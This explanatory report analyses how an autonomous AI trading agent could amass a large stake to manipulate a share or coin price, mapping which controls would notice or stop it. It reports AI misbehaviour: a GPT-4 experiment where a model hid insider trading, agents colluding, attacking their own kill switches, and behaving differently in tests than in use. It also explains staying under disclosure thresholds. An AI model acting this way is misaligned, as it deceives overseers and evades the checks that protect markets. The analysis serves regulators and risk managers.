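Suppose an autonomous trading agent tries to buy $1 billion of shares, or 5% of a company worth $20 billion, and $200 million of the shares trade each day. If the agent keeps to 10% of the daily volume, it buys $20 million a day and needs 50 trading days (about ten weeks). Reacting faster hardly shortens this, because the agent has to wait for other people to sell. It could buy half of the daily volume and finish in ten days, but it would pay higher prices and be much easier to notice.

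Price impact alone wouldn't make the agent rich. The purchases equal five days' volume, so with a daily volatility of 2% the square-root law gives a price rise of about 4.5%. The agent would pay about 3% above the starting price on average and finish with a paper gain of roughly $15 million. The law may not hold for such a slow purchase, and ordinary price movements over the same 50 days would typically add or subtract about $80 million. Selling the shares would take another 50 days and push the price back down. To profit from the higher price, the agent would need eager buyers or another holding whose value depends on that price.

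### Fifty days of buying

A broker has to find out whose account it is before the first purchase. American brokers must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. For a company, they must generally also identify anyone who owns at least 25% of it and one person who controls it. An AI agent has no passport or tax number, so the broker checks the agent's owner.

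The agent also has to pay for the shares. With an initial margin of 50%, the owner supplies $10 million a day and $500 million in total, and the broker lends the rest. A sensible credit limit at the broker would stop most customers on the first day.

If a customer has a large limit, the lender should notice that the collateral is getting harder to sell. After 25 days the agent holds $500 million of shares, and selling them at the same pace would take another 25 days. Credit Suisse had the right to demand more margin from Archegos in this situation but never used it. International standards also cap a bank's exposure to one client at 25% of its core capital. For a bank with $100 billion of core capital the cap is $25 billion, which is too high to restrict this agent.

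The SEC's large-trader rule applies from the first day, because its daily threshold is $20 million. The owner has to register, and its brokers have to watch for customers who should have registered but haven't. The rule counts purchases and sales, not holdings, so a fund that buys and sells the same $10 million of shares every day has to register too.

Reporting is stricter for some of the contracts that a trader could use to profit from a higher share price. American brokers report any customer who holds 200 or more option contracts on the same side of the market in one company's shares. If the share price is $100, 200 contracts cover only $2 million of shares. Brokers also report large customers' futures positions to the CFTC every day.

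Disclosure of the shares themselves comes much later. A fund manager with at least $100 million of American shares must publish its holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter, although a new manager doesn't have to start until after the end of the year. A person investing their own money doesn't have to file this report. Anyone who holds more than 5% of an American company must disclose it, usually within five business days, but some institutions have until 45 days after the quarter ends. The agent in the example would never have to make this disclosure. It stops at 5%, and its $1 billion buys only about 4.85% of the company because its purchases raise the price. In Britain the threshold is 3%, though regulated fund managers generally start at 5%.

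| Trading day | Position | Who should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | None | The broker, when it checks the owner's identity and sets a credit limit |
| 1 | $20 million | The SEC, through large-trader registration |
| 5 | $100 million | The public, if a fund manages the money, but only after the quarter or year ends |
| 25 | $500 million | The lender, whose collateral would take 25 days to sell |
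| About 30 | 3% of the company | The public, if the company and its listing were British |
| 50 | Just under 5% | Nobody new |

Surveillance should detect the buying within days, because one customer accounts for a tenth of the trading in a share. But buying $1 billion of shares is legal, and pension funds do it. An analyst would need other evidence of manipulation, such as purchases bunched just before the close, large buy orders that the agent keeps cancelling, or options that gain from the higher price.

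Most of these controls therefore reveal the position to somebody without stopping it. Early on, only the owner, the broker and the lender can easily stop the buying. If the agent used swaps, as Archegos did, its banks would own the shares, and swaps that settle in cash generally don't count towards the American 5% disclosure threshold. In 2021 the SEC proposed a rule requiring public reports of large swap positions, but it has not adopted it.

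### An agent at a fund or bank

An agent that works for a large fund starts with most of what it would need to manipulate a market. The fund's brokers checked the fund's identity years ago, its credit limits may already allow purchases of $20 million a day, and its lenders are used to large positions. The fund's own limits on the agent are therefore the most important control, because outsiders would see a familiar customer trading as usual.

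Few firms have given an agent this much freedom. The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of British financial firms in October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of respondents to the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to take actions such as executing trades or starting payments, even counting planned uses.

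These percentages count each firm equally, regardless of how much money it handles. The ten largest respondents had 62% of the AI systems that the firms considered most important, according to Lewis Silkin. One very large bank among the 2% would matter more than dozens of small insurers that use no agents.

One employee can build up a very large position inside a firm that already has credit. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that Jérôme Kerviel, a trader in Paris, had bought about €50 billion of futures on European share indices without authorisation. That was more than the bank's market value and about 400 times the €125 million limit for his whole desk. He was able to build the position in less than three weeks because index futures are far easier to buy in bulk than one company's shares.

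The bank sold the futures over three days while markets were falling. It lost €6.4 billion on them, or €4.9 billion after deducting the gains from Kerviel's earlier unauthorised trades. Kerviel had bet on the direction of the market, and there is no sign that he tried to profit from prices he had moved himself.

Société Générale's controls produced warnings about its trader Jérôme Kerviel. In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex asked the bank about his trading. The bank's inspectors later counted more than 70 alerts. They found that staff had mostly carried out the checks their procedures required, but had seldom asked further questions or told senior managers. Christine Lagarde, then France's finance minister, reported in February 2008 that some of the bank's controls had not worked and that the bank had not always acted properly on those that had. In July 2008 France's banking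 regulator fined the bank €4 million for serious deficiencies in its internal controls.

An agent in Kerviel's place might set off the same alerts. It would have no reason to hide its positions unless something in its training or instructions rewarded hiding them, as the pressure on GPT-4 to perform apparently did in the insider-trading experiment. But replacing the trader with a program doesn't fix Société Générale's main weakness, which was that people received warnings and left them unresolved.

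### An agent in a retail account

A retail customer's agent can borrow much less. Robinhood, for example, lets an agent trade only with what is in its own account. Even with an ordinary margin loan, the owner would need $500 million of their own money to reach $1 billion, and a broker would give a customer that rich a great deal of personal attention.

A broker knows who owns an account but may not know who is giving the orders. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November 2026 that banks may be unable to confirm whether a customer has authorised an agent that tries to act in the customer's account (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*). Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have restricted outside software's access to customers' accounts. These restrictions help against strangers, but not if the owner has connected an agent that behaves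 badly.

Many small accounts could reach the same total. If 50,000 customers each put in $10,000 and borrowed another $10,000, their agents could buy $1 billion of shares. If the purchases were spread over 50 days, each agent would buy $400 of shares a day. No account would come near the threshold for large traders, and each customer would have a different code in the SEC's order database. American law adds people's holdings together if they have agreed to act as a group, but agents that choose the same share because they run on the same model have probably not made such an agreement.

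This would be herding, not manipulation, unless somebody set it off on purpose. It would be dangerous mainly because each agent could take the others' purchases as a sign that the price was going to rise. Few of the controls are designed to detect it, because most monitor one customer at a time.

CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* argues more broadly that regulators ask banks how they use AI but overlook thousands of individuals, who have no compliance departments or reporting duties. It calls these people "invisible to every monitoring framework". Its author, a river researcher who had never traded before, built an agent that trades on prediction markets, where people bet on events.

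That is an exaggeration for shares, since brokers have to check and report every customer's orders. But those reports don't show which model chose an order. One of the author's proposals would address this by requiring AI companies to disclose how much trading their models do, since they can see the requests that trading software sends. The companies would still have to work out which requests led to real trades.

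### An agent on crypto venues

Crypto markets have the fewest checks on who is trading. Exchanges run by companies usually verify their customers' identities, but lending and trading programs on a blockchain don't. Traders generally don't have to register as large traders in a coin or disclose owning more than 5% of it. Anyone can look up what a wallet holds, but a single trader can use many wallets.

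Size is still limited, though. If a coin were worth $20 billion and traded $200 million a day, buying 5% of it at a tenth of the daily volume would take the same 50 days. A flash loan can't finance a position for that long. Some lending programs allow leverage of almost four, so the agent would need about $250 million of its own money. Many large lending programs also cap how much of any one coin they accept.

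The danger is greater in small coins. In a coin worth $20 million that trades $200,000 a day, the same 5% costs $1 million, which many people could pay without borrowing. An agent could attempt something like Eisenberg's scheme against Mango Markets with far less money than in the $1 billion example, and far fewer people would be watching.

| Control | Fund or bank | Retail account | Crypto venues |
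|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | On the firm, often years earlier | On the customer, not the agent | Usual at company-run exchanges, absent from lending programs |
| Limits on credit | Brokers and lenders set them, and large clients negotiate | Standard margin rules or no borrowing | Collateral only, with no review of the borrower |
| Checks on orders | The firm, its broker and the exchange | The broker and the exchange | Whatever the venue has built in |
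| Large-trader registration | From $20 million a day | The same, but few customers reach it | Generally none |
| Disclosure of holdings | Quarterly from $100 million, and above 5% of a company | Above 5% of a company | Generally none, though wallets are public |
| Surveillance | The firm, broker, exchange and regulator | The broker, exchange and regulator | Some exchanges, without a combined record of orders |

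### When controls fail together

Several controls give good protection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose four controls could each stop an attempt at manipulation, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 100 million attempts (100 × 100 × 100 × 100). Now suppose something disables all four at the same time once in 1,000 attempts. This shared cause is 100,000 times more likely than four separate failures, so it accounts for nearly all of the risk.

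| Situation | Chance that all four controls fail |
|---|---|
| Each fails independently once in 100 attempts | 1 in 100 million |
| The same, plus a shared cause once in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Each control becomes ten times more reliable, same shared cause | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Original controls, shared cause half as common | About 1 in 2,000 |

In this example, it barely helps to make every control ten times more reliable or to add a fifth that depends on the same thing as the others. The numbers are only an illustration, because nobody publishes real failure rates for these controls, but controls have failed from shared causes in the past. At Citigroup, one missing price feed spoiled both the figure the trader checked and the warning that should have shown the basket's total value. Archegos' banks had separate credit departments, but they relied on what Archegos told them.

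The same problem arises over time. If each day were an independent chance, a surveillance system with a 5% chance of detecting the agent on any given day would have a 92% chance of detecting it within 50 days. But if the system misses the agent because someone set the alert threshold too high, it will miss the agent on all 50 days.

AI creates new ways for several controls to fail at once. In the British survey, three companies provided 54% of firms' connections to outside AI models, and three provided 79% of their connections to cloud and computing services, according to Lewis Silkin. The Bank of England noted in July 2026 that trading firms use their more autonomous AI systems for surveillance as well as research and coding, so a trading agent and the software monitoring it could share a model and its blind spots.

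An agent might also attack the controls. The Bank of England's July report warns that the most advanced models are increasingly able to find and exploit weaknesses in software, although it discusses this as a cyberattack risk, not a risk from trading agents. A credit limit, a position monitor and a kill switch may all run on one firm's computers, so a single break-in could disable all three. The clearing house, the lender and the regulator keep their own records on other systems, so those records are a much better safeguard against such a break-in than another check inside the firm.

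### Official judgements of the danger

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) comes closest to describing a program that profits from trouble it has caused. It warns that advanced trading models might learn that market stress makes them more likely to profit, and then act to make stress more likely. It adds that models could collude or otherwise manipulate markets "without the human manager's intention or awareness". The warning concerns a future in which models trade with more autonomy. When the report was published, autonomous AI trading models did not appear to be in widespread use.

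The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, has since grown more worried about the near future. According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would pose systemic risk, but the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". Business Quarter reports that in November the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. In a report that month, the Bank said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups, but it linked those incidents to cyber and operational risks rather than to manipulation.

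Jonathan Hall, the committee member whose 2024 speech imagined a program that profits from instability, has followed a similar path. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that in October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The statements are compatible because the first described the present and the second what could happen.

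Barr also warned in November that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets. CNA reports that 87% of contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence about manipulation, because respondents pointed to cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and profits that might disappoint.

These warnings are not fully independent, because Hall sits on the committee that issued the Bank's assessments, and the April 2025 report cites his speech. None of the officials gives a probability. Their judgements are also about threats to the whole financial system. An agent could manipulate the shares of one $20 billion company, or a small coin, without causing such a threat, so a finding of no systemic risk wouldn't mean that the $1 billion attempt would fail.

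The Bank of England expects that firms may let agents trade for themselves once the agents start to outperform older models in tests. In her June speech, Breeden pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in testing and in real use, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. If a trading agent did this, the firm might use the same misleading test results both to approve it and to set generous limits.
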